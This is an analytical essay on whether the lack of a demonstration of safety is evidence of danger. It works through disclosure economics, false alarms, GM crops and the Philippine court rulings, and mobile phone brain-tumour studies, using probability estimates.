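This result depends on strong assumptions. The firm must know the quality of its product, buyers must know that it knows, proof must cost nothing, and false proof must be impossible. Suppose instead that proving quality costs $25. The makers of the two best seats still disclose, since they keep $75 and $55 after paying for the proof. The other three seats are worth $40 on average, so the maker of the $60 seat, who would keep only $35 after disclosing, stays silent. One of these three seats is dangerous, so a maker's silence raises the probability of danger from 20% to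 only 33%.

If proof costs $45, even the maker of the best seat stays silent, because it would keep only $55 after paying for proof, and buyers already pay $60 without it. All five firms stay silent, so the probability of danger remains 20%. The same happens when proof is impossible. Treating these firms' silence as suspicious means applying a result that assumes proof is free.

Boyan Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) added such a cost to the theory and concluded that firms would disclose more than was best for society, and that the government should subsidise sales without disclosure rather than make disclosure compulsory. He cautioned that this seemed to depend on special features of his model, in particular the assumption that firms cannot misrepresent quality. Drug regulators cannot assume this. Merrell made glowing claims about thalidomide, and much of Kelsey's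 work consisted of finding out that little evidence supported them.

The inference is also weaker when firms may not know how safe their own seats are. Suppose again that proof is free, but each firm has only a 50% chance of having tested its seat, and buyers cannot tell which have. A firm that has tested a $40 seat can now stay silent and pass for one that never tested. The makers of the three best seats disclose their results if they have any, and everyone else is silent. Buyers then value a silent firm's seat at about $51, and the probability that it is dangerous is 29%. A firm that expects bad results can exploit this by not testing. A regulator can prevent that by requiring firms to test their seats and disclose the results.

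On Angell's reading of the documents, Dow Corning looked more like a company that had never tested its implants than one that had hidden a bad result. Merrell's position on nerve damage is less clear. European labels already carried a warning, and Murray had seen the letter in the *British Medical Journal* but had not mentioned it to Kelsey. The FDA investigated whether Merrell had been negligent, but Kelsey recalled that it could not establish anything. Neither company had studied the question that mattered most, which for Merrell was the effect of its drug in early pregnancy, so neither had a result on that question to hide.

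### Alarms that critics called false

Thalidomide is famous because it was a disaster. A sleeping pill that the FDA held up for two years and that turned out to be harmless would have attracted little attention, so two well-known cases cannot show how often unproven products are dangerous. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) has a similar limitation, because all its case studies concerned warnings that authorities had wrongly ignored. In the second volume (2013), Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* looked for cases in which authorities had acted on warnings that turned out to be wrong.

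Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that regulators overreacted. Most came from a few books and articles by critics of health scares. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. To sort the cases, they consulted international reviews first, then national ones, and then the journals.

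| Hansen and Tickner's category | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 |
| Authorities never regulated | 11 |
| The critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Real false alarm | 4 |

The four actual false alarms were the US swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiated food, and the planting of extra maize in 1971 against a crop disease that did much less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their review does refute critics who cite long lists of scares without checking them, since 28 of the alleged false alarms concerned real risks.

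Four of the 88 alarms (4.5%) were classed as false, but the true number may be higher. A case is classed that way only when someone has come close to demonstrating safety, which can be hard to do. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Many of the 32 undecided cases, which include breast implants, may concern harmless things. If all of them do, 36 of the alarms were false, or 41%.

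The definition also leaves out false alarms that caused harm without any action by a regulator. One of the 11 cases in the "never regulated" group is Bendectin, a morning sickness drug made by Merrell's corporate successor. The company withdrew it in 1983 under pressure from lawsuits over birth defects, although the studies did not support the charge. Bendectin does not meet Hansen and Tickner's definition of a regulatory false alarm because no authority had banned it, but it was still a false alarm for someone asking whether the accusation was true.

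None of the four false alarms clearly shows regulators acting only because safety had not been demonstrated. One concerned a virus and another a crop disease. With saccharin, regulators had studies in which rats developed bladder cancer, though scientists later judged the mechanism irrelevant to humans. The FDA withdrew its permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring.

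Irradiated food also shows that a harmless product can go a long time without a demonstration of safety. Researchers could not isolate all the new chemicals that radiation produced and test each one separately. Nor could they build in a safety margin by using very high doses, because the animals refused to eat the food. The FDA reviewed more than 400 toxicological studies from the years up to 1982 and considered only five good enough to support safety on their own. For much of that time, there was no accepted demonstration of safety mainly because the food was difficult to test.

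The swine flu campaign shows that a precaution can carry its own risks. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and vaccinated about 40 million Americans, but the epidemic never came. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, appeared in about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. According to Hansen and Tickner, many of the scientists who met President Ford before the campaign believed the vaccine was safe and saw mass vaccination as the cautious choice.

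Hansen and Tickner's sample can't tell us how likely an unproven product is to be dangerous, whatever the right count of false alarms. To estimate that probability, researchers would have to list all the products of some kind that lacked a safety demonstration on a given date, including those that nobody worried about, and find out years later how many had proved harmful. The sample includes only cases in which somebody raised an alarm and somebody else called it false. If 100 of 10,000 unproven products are dangerous, and people raise alarms about 60 of the dangerous ones and 40 of the harmless ones, a perfect review of the alarms will show that 60% were justified, although only 1% of the unproven products are dangerous.

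## Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have changed in the laboratory, usually by adding a gene from another species. Critics often want a demonstration that the whole category is safe, whereas thalidomide was a single drug, and a regulator could list the studies it needed. When a Philippine court halted two GM crops in April 2024, the Greenpeace campaigner Wilhelmina Pelegrina said that GM crops "have never been proven safe", according to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. By then regulators in several countries had approved one of the two as food. Whether she was right depends on which crops she meant and what she would accept as proof.

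### The ruin argument

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) states the demand for a demonstration of safety most rigorously. It holds that if an action is suspected of threatening severe harm to the public, its promoters must show with "scientific near-certainty" that it is safe. It limits this rule to threats of ruin, meaning a loss from which a whole system cannot recover, such as the extinction of humanity.

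Taleb and his co-authors begin their argument with repeated risks. If each of n actions independently carries a chance p of ruin, the chance that at least one brings ruin is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in 10,000, this comes to about 10% after 1,000 actions, 63% after 10,000 and 99% after 46,000. Each risk looks reasonable on its own, but a society that keeps taking such risks will almost certainly be ruined. They therefore treat total ruin as if it were inevitable whenever there is a genuine risk of it.

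They add that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. They also argue that no one can wait for evidence, because the first clear evidence would come only when the ruin had happened.

Taleb and colleagues argue that GM crops belong in this category because their effects can spread. Modified plants can cross with wild relatives, and nobody can then recall the genes. Maize reaches almost everyone through syrup, oil and starch, and in 2014 nearly 90% of US maize was genetically modified. Traditional breeders changed plants slowly and locally, so a harmful variety tended to die out where it arose, whereas a company can put a new gene into fields across the world within a few years. They would judge small amounts of nuclear power by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because a nuclear accident may be terrible but usually stays local.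 They do not say how a GM crop would cause ruin, and they think analysts can establish that harm could spread without knowing what the harm would be.

"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" also responds to the objection that nothing is totally safe and that people cross the road anyway. It argues that a pedestrian's mistake kills one person and does not lead everyone else to make the same mistake.

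The conclusion is a rule about what to do, so it can hold even if GM crops are probably safe. But it does require each new crop to carry a real chance of ruin, which the formula cannot establish. If the first crop carried a one in 10,000 chance and each later crop carried half the chance of the one before, because scientists were learning, the total chance would never exceed one in 5,000, however many crops followed. If a particular crop carries no chance of ruin, planting it repeatedly adds no risk of ruin.

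Refusing a crop might also, with some minute probability, contribute to a global catastrophe, for example if a new plant disease struck and only genetic engineers could have produced a resistant variety in time. If every non-zero chance of ruin counts as infinitely bad, then both choices are infinitely bad and the rule cannot decide between them. Taleb and colleagues avoid this problem by treating some risks as practically zero, such as natural variation, which life has survived for three billion years. That is sensible, but most plant geneticists would also treat the risk from a rice plant with two extra genes as practically zero. The disagreement is then about which risks are small enough to ignore, which is a question of biology.

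The biological distinction Taleb and colleagues draw between genetic engineering and conventional breeding is also less sharp than their argument needs. Since the 1920s breeders have irradiated seeds to produce random mutations, and farmers grow the descendants of those plants without any special controls. The maize blight of 1970, which destroyed about 15% of the US crop, spread because most farmers had planted conventionally bred hybrids with the same weakness. Taleb and colleagues agree that planting one crop over vast areas is dangerous in itself, but maintain that engineering makes the danger much greater.

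They are right that a clean record is weak evidence against a rare catastrophe. If the world had grown 300 different GM crops without a catastrophe, the rule of three would still allow a chance of up to 1% per crop, and nobody would accept that risk of global ruin. Reassurance has to come from knowing how genes spread and what they do. The argument has long been used outside agriculture, and campaigners have since extended it to advanced AI.

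### Whether scientists agree

A critic can doubt that GM crops are safe without expecting a catastrophe. In *No scientific consensus on GMO safety*, Hilbeck, Binimelis and colleagues (2015) published a statement signed by more than 300 researchers. The signatories say that the evidence is too scarce and contradictory to establish whether GM crops are safe. They support precaution in the meantime but do not call the crops unsafe.

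Critics have specific complaints about the safety evidence. A review of animal studies found about as many research groups raising serious concerns as finding the crops as safe and nutritious as conventional ones. Companies that sell the crops, or their associates, had done most of the favourable work. Researchers who wanted modified seed often had to sign contracts that gave the developer a say over publication. Many feeding trials lasted 90 days, a small part of a rat's life. Nobody labelled or monitored the GM food Americans ate, so researchers could not identify who had eaten it to test the popular claim that trillions of GM meals have caused no ill effects.

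The point about contracts matters most for the likelihood ratio, because if developers can suppress bad results, a dangerous crop is more likely to pass for safe, which raises f. The number of research groups is much less informative, since a large, careful trial and a small, poor one each count as one group.

The plant scientist Kevin Folta replied within days in *We Declare No Consensus!* (kfolta, 2015), pointing out that the US National Academies of Science, the American Medical Association and dozens of other bodies consider these crops no riskier than conventionally bred ones. Hilbeck and her co-authors cite the same medical association's remark that there is "a small potential for adverse events" and its call for compulsory notification before a crop goes on sale. Both accounts can be accurate, because the official bodies were mostly comparing crops already on the market with conventional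 crops, while the signatories were rejecting a blanket verdict on everything that genetic engineers might make.

Katiraee (2015), in *Why no one will ever “prove that GMOs are safe”*, rejects the demand for proof altogether. She imagines trying to prove that drinking water is safe. Researchers would have to choose one harm, such as breast cancer, and one population, such as people who have lived around San Francisco for 10 to 20 years and drink two to four cups of tap water a day. If they found no excess of cancer, they would have some evidence about that harm in that population, but not proof that water is safe, and drinking too much water can kill. Katiraee concludes that people should ask whether a food carries more risk than the alternative, and in what respect.

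That is enough to reject the demand for complete certainty. But she then says that "A does not cause B" stands until somebody shows otherwise. This rule is convenient for organising research but unreliable as a guide to belief, because a trial too small to detect a harm will leave the assumption of no harm in place whether or not the harm is real.

Katiraee also explains that many studies are missing because funders want a plausible mechanism before they pay. Nobody has tested whether herbicide-tolerant maize causes Alzheimer's disease, just as nobody has tested whether pomegranates cause baldness. She admits that this policy may miss some harms. But because of it, s is close to zero for most such questions, so the missing study is no evidence of danger.

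### Why nobody can test the whole category

The term "genetically modified" describes how a plant was made, but gives little information about what it contains. One such crop contains a protein that kills caterpillars, another tolerates a weedkiller, and a third makes a vitamin. No one could demonstrate that every possible genetically modified plant is safe, because an engineer could, in principle, make a tomato that produces a deadly poison.

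Developers have made at least one hazardous GM plant. In the 1990s a seed company put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to improve them as animal feed. In 1996, tests on people with Brazil nut allergy showed that the soybeans contained a major allergen, and the company dropped them. Katiraee cites this study as an example of testing that worked. A reader of her article raised the case of StarLink, a maize that US regulators had approved only for animals because its insecticidal protein, Cry9C, might cause allergies. In 2000 the controls failed, and StarLink turned up in taco shells. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention examined people who had reported reactions and found no sign that they were allergic to Cry9C.

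Even a single crop is hard to test as a whole food. Toxicologists use a hundredfold margin for chemicals, but a person who normally eats 300 grams of rice a day would have to eat 30 kilograms to reach it. Laboratory rats cannot be fed enough either, because a diet made almost entirely of maize harms them through lack of other nutrients. Researchers therefore seldom make the tested crop more than a third of the diet, which leaves only a small margin over heavy human consumption.

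The health effects of GM foods are also hard to study in people. Where nearly everyone eats GM ingredients, few people are left for an unexposed comparison group, and those who avoid GM ingredients tend to differ from others in income, diet and smoking. US law has required disclosure on many GM foods since 2022, but the disclosures don't show how much of these foods anyone eats or for how long.

### Comparing a new plant with ordinary ones

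Regulators have replaced the unanswerable question with the narrower one of whether a particular plant differs in any important way from plants people already eat. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, set out the statistical method in 2010 guidance, and the EU later made it compulsory. A developer grows the GM plant beside its closest conventional relative and several commercial varieties. The trials must cover at least eight sites, with four plots of each plant at every site, and include at least six commercial varieties overall. Laboratories then measure dozens of nutrients, natural toxins and other components.

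The statisticians test whether the GM plant differs from its relative and whether it falls within the range of the ordinary varieties. To set the limits of that range, they estimate how much the ordinary varieties differ from one another, after allowing for differences between sites and plots. They place the limits so that another ordinary variety would fall between them about 95% of the time.

Suppose that ordinary varieties average 10 units of some nutrient and the limits are 8 and 12. The GM plant averages 10.5, with a confidence interval from 9.8 to 11.2, while its relative averages 9.5. The two plants may differ significantly, but the GM plant is equivalent to ordinary food for this nutrient because its whole interval lies within the limits. If its interval ran from 10.6 to 12.4, EFSA would call equivalence more likely than not and would investigate further.

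In the equivalence test, statisticians make the opposite assumption to Katiraee's and presume that the plant lies outside the limits until the data show otherwise. A developer who runs a small, noisy trial gets a wide interval and fails. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. Ordinary foods can meet it, but not on every measurement, since a conventional variety tested for 60 components would on average fall outside the limits on three. EFSA therefore treats a failure as a reason to investigate.

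The method can miss differences, because laboratories find only the substances they measure and a highly variable set of ordinary varieties produces wide limits. It also cannot show whether a deliberate change is safe. A rice engineered to make a vitamin is supposed to differ from other rice, so experts assess its new proteins separately. They compare the proteins with known toxins and allergens, check how fast digestive juices break them down, and may feed mice the purified protein, which can be given in much larger doses than a whole food.

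### Feeding GM maize to rats

The European Union also funded independent feeding trials through two projects, GRACE and G-TwYST, which partly address the complaint about industry funding.

GRACE tested MON810, a maize that makes its own insecticide, in 90-day rat trials published in 2014. Each group had 16 males and 16 females, housed in pairs, and the GM groups ate feed that was 11% or 33% MON810. A one-year trial followed, under an international guideline that calls for at least 20 animals of each sex per group. The researchers found no adverse effects in the 90-day trials or the one-year trial.

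How reassuring this is depends on how small an effect the trials could detect. Two rats in a cage share their food, so the proper unit of analysis is the cage, and each group had 16 cages. By the usual formula, that gives about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation. If the rats' weights have a standard deviation of 30 grams, for example, the trial would probably detect an average change of 30 grams but miss one of 10 grams.

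G-TwYST arose from the controversy over a 2012 study in which Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues reported that rats fed NK603, a herbicide-tolerant maize, developed more tumours. They had used only ten rats of each sex per group, from a strain that often develops tumours anyway, and the journal retracted the paper. Another journal republished it in 2014, and Hilbeck and her co-authors list it among the disturbing results. G-TwYST repeated the trial over two years, with 50 rats of each sex per group and feed containing up to 33% NK603. Steinberg and colleagues published the results in 2019 and found no adverse effects from the maize, whether or not farmers had sprayed it with the herbicide.

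Even with fifty rats instead of ten, a trial can't reliably detect a modest risk. If a tumour normally appears in 10% of rats, the rate would have to rise to about a third for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A maize that raised the rate from 10% to 15% would pass about nine times in ten. In such trials, f is therefore low for a powerful carcinogen and high for a weak one. The researchers themselves advised against routine feeding trials where a plant's composition gives no reason for concern, since the trials add cost and use animals but reveal little.

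### Disease in North America and Europe

*Genetically Engineered Crops*, a 2016 report by the US National Academies, reviewed more than 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops were less safe than foods from conventional ones.

Because human studies were lacking, the committee also compared disease trends in North America and Europe. Americans and Canadians began eating GM ingredients in the mid-1990s, while people in Britain and Western Europe have eaten very little of them directly. If these foods caused a common disease, its rate should have risen in North America from that time and not in Europe. The committee looked at cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, coeliac disease, food allergy and autism. Several of these had become more common, but in both regions, and the committee found no pattern that matched the arrival of GM food.

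Comparing national trends in North America and Europe provides good evidence against a large effect, but only weak evidence against a small one. The two populations differ in many other ways, and changes in smoking, weight and screening would hide an increase of a few per cent in a common cancer. Hansson estimates that even well-designed epidemiological studies can miss an increase smaller than a tenth of the background rate, and a comparison of national trends is much cruder.

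Evidence since 2016, including the two-year rat trial, has pointed the same way. Pellegrino and colleagues combined 21 years of field data in *Impact of genetically engineered maize on agronomic, environmental and toxicological traits* (2018) and found lower levels of fungal toxins in GM maize than in conventional maize, probably because insects had made fewer holes for the fungus to enter. At a 2026 workshop for Philippine judges, the public health specialist Nina Gloriani said that data from 2016 to 2025 confirmed no adverse effects (ISAAA, *The Future of Food and Law II*, 2026). ISAAA promotes biotech crops and organised the workshop with an industry association, so the summary deserves some caution.

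### Golden Rice and Bt eggplant in court

Philippine judges have had to decide what follows when opponents say that this is not enough to show safety. Their cases concern Bt eggplant, which contains a bacterial gene for a protein that kills the fruit and shoot borer, and Golden Rice, which makes beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A.

In the first case, Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, asked the Supreme Court in 2012 to stop the University of the Philippines Los Baños from running field trials of a genetically modified eggplant. They argued that the law presumed the plant harmful and that no independent, peer-reviewed study had shown it to be safe. They sought a writ of kalikasan ("nature"), which protects people from environmental damage across two or more cities or provinces. The Court of Appeals halted the trials in 2013. On 8 December 2015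 the Supreme Court upheld that decision, banned the trials permanently, struck down the government's rules on GM crops and froze all new applications until better rules were in place.

Less than eight months later, on 26 July 2016, the Supreme Court set aside its own ruling. The trials had finished and their permits had expired before the first judgment in 2013, so there was nothing left to stop. The judges expressly declined to say whether the eggplant was safe. They also noted that the completed trials could supply data for later research, and that a ruling might hold research back. Banning field trials because nobody has demonstrated safety also prevents anyone from demonstrating it, which drives s towards zero.

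The Philippine government approved Golden Rice for planting in 2021 and Bt eggplant in 2022, and MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others went back to court. On 17 April 2024, the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) prohibited growing either crop until government agencies submitted "proof of safety and compliance with all legal requirements". It applied the precautionary principle because it found uncertainty, possible irreversible harm and possible serious harm. It held that the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to change the status quo.

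The judges acknowledged a comprehensive literature showing that GM foods are safe, but independent studies and anecdotes kept them from ruling out serious risks. One witness, an organic farmer, feared for his livelihood and said that the direct effect on health would not be great. Another, the agronomist Teodoro Mendoza, testified that insects may cross-pollinate up to 48% of eggplants and that a bee can fly four kilometres. His testimony is relevant evidence that the gene would spread, but it does not establish whether the spread would do any harm.

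At one point the court came close to inferring danger from uncertainty. It wrote that grave threats arise "by reason of the conflicting scientific views and uncertainties". Disagreement among experts cannot make an eggplant harmful, though it can justify waiting if little is lost by doing so.

Other parts of the judgment are better supported. Officials admitted that they did no independent monitoring, and the permits for growing and eating the crops no longer had an expiry date. The committee that endorsed the Golden Rice field trial did not include the elected local official required by the rules. The agencies can correct these faults, but it is less clear how they could supply "proof of safety", because the order sets no acceptable level of harm.

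According to PhilRice, the government institute that developed the rice with the International Rice Research Institute, regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had all cleared it as food by May 2018, and the Philippine regulator did so in December 2019. These decisions did not settle the environmental questions.

The April order had also suspended applications for every other GM organism, including imports. On 15 August 2024 the court removed that part because the other applicants had never had a hearing. BusinessWorld's *Court of Appeals narrows scope of GMO ruling after gov’t motion* reports the government's warning that a ban on imported feed would badly hurt pig and poultry farmers. Even Mendoza, who supported the ruling, said the livestock industry would die without the change.

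PhilRice then appealed to the Supreme Court, announcing the appeal on 5 November (PhilRice, 2024). The appeal appears to be undecided as of early October 2026, which leaves the orders against the two crops in force. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* mentions "Supreme Court rulings" on them, but this may refer to the Court of Appeals decision. The same article reports that in April 2026 regulators approved another GM rice, enriched with iron and zinc, for planting over MASIPAG's objections.

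### What the delay costs

Vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year worldwide, and half of them die within 12 months, according to World Health Organization figures cited by TRT World. Golden Rice in one country could have prevented only a small part of this harm. PhilRice had harvested its first 100 tons or so from 17 sites in late 2022 and planned to reach every household at risk of the deficiency by 2027, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *From potential to progress* (2023). Opponents doubt that the rice would have helped much, citing an Indian study in which the beta-carotene was negligible and broke down quickly. Taleb and colleagues point out that governments can add vitamins to food in other ways. These are good questions about the size of the benefit, but they have no bearing on whether the rice is harmful.

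For the eggplant, the loss is mostly money. The borer can destroy 50% to 75% of the fruit. Genetic Literacy Project's *Insect-resistant Bt eggplant recently approved in the Philippines could triple farmers’ incomes* (2023) describes a study in which farmers kept 50,330 pesos of every 100,000 in sales with the Bt variety and 16,880 with conventional ones. The website favours GM crops, and a single study may overstate their benefits, but even half that gain would matter to a poor farmer.

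The Philippine science academy (NAST PHL) objected to the ruling on these grounds. In its *766 more national scientists academicians and top scientists* (2024), the academy's agricultural division complained that the court was unnecessarily delaying overdue innovations. Under the court's own rules, judges who apply the precautionary principle must consider threats to human life or health. Blindness from a poor diet is also such a threat, so the principle does not obviously favour the status quo. The decision threshold from the start of this discussion requires estimating both the benefit and the loss.

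### Hypothetical risks in European law

European courts have set a minimum for the evidence behind a precautionary ban. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the drug company challenged an EU ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The EU feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people. The Court of First Instance held that authorities may not base a preventive measure on a purely hypothetical risk, founded on conjecture that science has not verified. Authorities need not prove the danger, but the available scientific data must adequately support the risk, even if its reality and extent remain uncertain. The court also said that authorities could not demand zero risk, since nobody can demonstrate it.

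Pfizer still lost, because there was a known mechanism and some supporting data, even though experts disagreed about virginiamycin and the EU's own scientific committee had seen no immediate danger. The rule therefore allows precautionary bans, but not ones that rest only on the absence of proof. The philosopher David Resnik proposes a similar rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people should take reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible, and he counts a threat as plausible if it has scientific support, such as an analogy or a precedent, even if it is not highly probable.

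Italy banned MON810, a GM maize, as an emergency measure, although the European Food Safety Authority had found no new evidence of danger. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that a government could not take such a measure unless a serious risk was evident, and that the precautionary principle did not lower this requirement. Since 2015, however, EU countries have been able to ban the growing of GM crops without claiming that they are dangerous, for reasons such as land use or effects on farmers' livelihoods.

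Gene editing often changes a few letters of a plant's own DNA without adding foreign genes. Since a 2018 court judgment, the EU has applied its full GM rules to gene-edited plants. In December 2025 negotiators agreed to exempt those that conventional breeding could also have produced, after a two-year transition. In July 2026 The Ecologist's *Gene editing regulations ruled unlawful* still called the new rules "proposed". It also reported that the English High Court had found England's looser rules unlawful because officials had misinformed a minister about his powers. The ruling concerned how the government made the rules and does not show that gene-edited food is harmful.

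### Estimates for one crop and for all of them

Golden Rice is specific enough for a rough calculation. Let "dangerous" mean clearly more harmful to eat than ordinary rice. Its added genes come from maize and a common soil bacterium, and carrots and leafy vegetables contain the same beta-carotene, so a 1% prior probability of danger seems generous to the critics. Its developers wanted approval and had the means to seek it, so if the rice was safe, an accepted demonstration of safety would very probably exist by now, and we can let s be 0.9. The regulators relied largely on the developers' own data and could not have detected a small chronic effect, so let f be 0.1.

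But four authorities have accepted a demonstration that Golden Rice is safe as food. The relevant ratio is therefore f / s, the chance of an acceptance if the rice is dangerous divided by the chance if it is safe. This ratio is one ninth, which lowers the probability of danger from 1% to about 0.1%. The four acceptances should not count as four separate tests, because the authorities examined much the same studies.

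A critic may answer that only a long trial in people would be a real demonstration. Hardly any food has had one, so s might then be 0.01 and f 0.005. This stricter standard makes it true that the demonstration is missing, but the ratio is then 0.995 / 0.99, or about 1.005. The lack of a demonstration is therefore almost no evidence of danger, and the probability of danger stays at 1%.

The numbers are less certain for the environment. When the first petitioners went to court over Bt eggplant in 2012, the field trials were still producing data, so s was low and the lack of a demonstration of safety was weak evidence of danger. Years of farming can raise s, but only if somebody monitors the fields, so the Court of Appeals' complaint about monitoring matters more than its demand for proof.

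Applying the same calculation to GM crops as a class requires a definition of a dangerous class. If one harmful plant is enough, the Brazil nut soybean already makes the class dangerous, and the prior is 100%. If the claim concerns every possible GM crop, no demonstration of safety is possible and the ratio is 1. A more useful claim is that at least one crop now on sale is dangerous. Suppose there are 200 of them, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being dangerous. The probability that all are safe is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%, which leaves an 18% chance that at least one is not. Someone can therefore reasonably doubt that all GM crops are safe while having almost no reason to fear any particular one.

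## Mobile phone radiation

Mobile phones use radio waves, and the user's head absorbs some of the energy during a call. Unlike X-rays, radio waves are too weak to damage DNA directly. Their best-established effect is heating, and exposure limits keep the heating from a phone within the normal variation in body temperature. Since the 1990s, many people have suspected that phones cause brain tumours. Researchers can test this suspicion better than the fears about GM food, because they can compare people who used phones early or often with people who did not. They have done so for a quarter of a century, and campaigners still object that nobody has shown phones to be safe.

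In May 2000, a British expert group led by the biologist Sir William Stewart gave this objection some official support. Its report, *Mobile Phones and Health*, concluded that, on balance, the evidence suggested that exposure below the guidelines did not harm the general population. But some experiments suggested biological effects at those levels, so the group could not call phones "totally without potential adverse health effects". It recommended discouraging children from making non-essential calls, telling buyers how much radiation each model produced, and funding more research.

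### Why IARC cannot clear phones

In May 2011 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified radiofrequency fields as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", or Group 2B. IARC classifies things by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer at all, not by how many cancers they cause at ordinary doses. Group 2B has more than 300 entries, including aloe vera extract and traditional Asian pickled vegetables.

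For phones, IARC's experts found "limited" evidence in both people and animals. IARC calls human evidence limited when a causal link is credible but researchers cannot confidently rule out chance, bias or some other difference between the groups. *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk*, a 2024 review for the WHO by Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, says the verdict rested mainly on two large studies that had linked phones to glioma, an often malignant tumour of the brain's supporting cells, and to acoustic neuroma, a benign tumour of the nerve that serves hearing and balance.

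Group 1 in the scheme means "carcinogenic", Group 2A "probably carcinogenic" and Group 3 "not classifiable". IARC used to have a Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Of the about 1,000 agents it evaluated, it put only one there, caprolactam, a chemical used to make nylon. In 2019 IARC abolished Group 4 and moved caprolactam to Group 3. The most favourable verdict phones could now receive is therefore "not classifiable".

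Even if only half of those 1,000 agents were harmless, a harmless one had about a one in 500 chance of reaching Group 4. With s that low, the lack of a Group 4 classification could raise the odds of danger by at most 0.2%. Since 2019 s has been zero, so the lack of IARC clearance is no evidence that phones are dangerous. The studies behind the 2011 classification are evidence, but they have to be judged on their merits and alongside later studies. IARC's advisers have twice recommended a new evaluation as a high priority.

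### What happened to phone users

Much of the early evidence came from case–control studies, in which researchers ask people with a tumour, and similar people without one, how much they used a phone. The largest was Interphone, which covered 13 countries. In a cohort study, researchers record phone use first and then track who falls ill. Cohort studies have followed Danish phone subscribers, British women in the Million Women Study, and volunteers in five European countries in COSMOS. *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk* (Feychting, Schüz and colleagues, 2024) reports on COSMOS, which was designed to overcome the weaknesses of the earlier work.

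The table gives relative risks, or the closely similar odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals. The figures are for glioma, except in the Danish row, which covers all brain tumours.

| Study | Size | Users compared with non-users | Longest or heaviest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interphone (2010) | 2,708 people with glioma, plus controls | 0.81 (0.70–0.94) | 1.40 (1.03–1.89) for 1,640 hours of calls or more |
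| Danish subscribers (2006) | 420,095 subscribers | 1.0 (0.9–1.1) | 0.66 (0.44–0.95) after 10 years |
| Million Women Study (2022) | 776,156 women | 0.89 (0.80–0.99) | Total call time not recorded |
| COSMOS (2024) | 264,574 people | 1.00 (0.98–1.02) per 100 hours of calls | 1.07 (0.62–1.86) for 1,908 hours or more |
| WHO-commissioned review (2024) | 63 articles, 22 countries | 1.01 (0.89–1.13) | 1.13 after 10 years (interval includes 1) |

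Interphone's overall figure, taken literally, would mean that phones prevent about a fifth of gliomas. A more likely explanation is that healthy people without phones were less willing to take part, which made phone use look too common among the controls. The raised risk it found among the heaviest users may also be an error. The researchers interviewed patients after diagnosis, when a tumour or its treatment may have affected their memory. Feychting and colleagues note that people in the heaviest group reported over four times as many hours as their operators had recorded.

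Critics draw a different conclusion from the same data. *Evaluation of Mobile Phone and Cordless Phone Use and Glioma Risk*, a 2017 paper by Michael Carlberg and Lennart Hardell, cites an Interphone analysis that compares long-term users with people who had owned a phone for only a year or two. Everyone in that comparison had a phone, so the reluctance of people without one to take part matters less. The odds ratio after ten years was 2.18 (1.43–3.31). Hardell and Carlberg's own Swedish studies gave 1.55 after ten years and 2.18 after twenty. A meta-analysis, *Mobile phone use and glioma risk*, found no increase in risk among users as a whole but an odds ratio of 1.44 (1.08–1.91) after ten years. If tumours take a decade or more to develop, an average over all users could hide a real risk.

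The cohorts do not depend on patients' memories, but the earlier ones measured phone use crudely. The Danish researchers knew who had a private subscription but not how much anyone talked, and people with company phones ended up in the comparison group. If phones raised the risk by 50% and half of the comparison group used them too, the study would show an increase of only 20%, because 1.5 / (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.2.

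*Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies on the Relationship Between Mobile Phone Use*, a 2026 paper by Michael Kundi and Hans-Peter Hutter, raises an objection to the Million Women Study. Phones might make existing tumours grow faster without starting new ones, so that doctors find the tumours earlier. Kundi and Hutter calculate that if phones brought diagnosis forward by about a third of the time a woman had used one, the study would still show a relative risk of about 0.98. If their model is right, the study cannot rule out this harm, but it also provides no evidence for it.

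COSMOS addressed several of these complaints. It recruited people between 2007 and 2012, partly with money from the British research programme that followed the Stewart report. It asked them about lifetime phone use, checked their answers against three months of operators' records, and then looked for tumours in national cancer registers. Nearly a third of the participants had used a phone for at least 15 years before they joined, and their relative risk of glioma was 0.97 (0.62–1.52). The heaviest quarter of users had probably actually spent more time on calls than Interphone's heaviest group.

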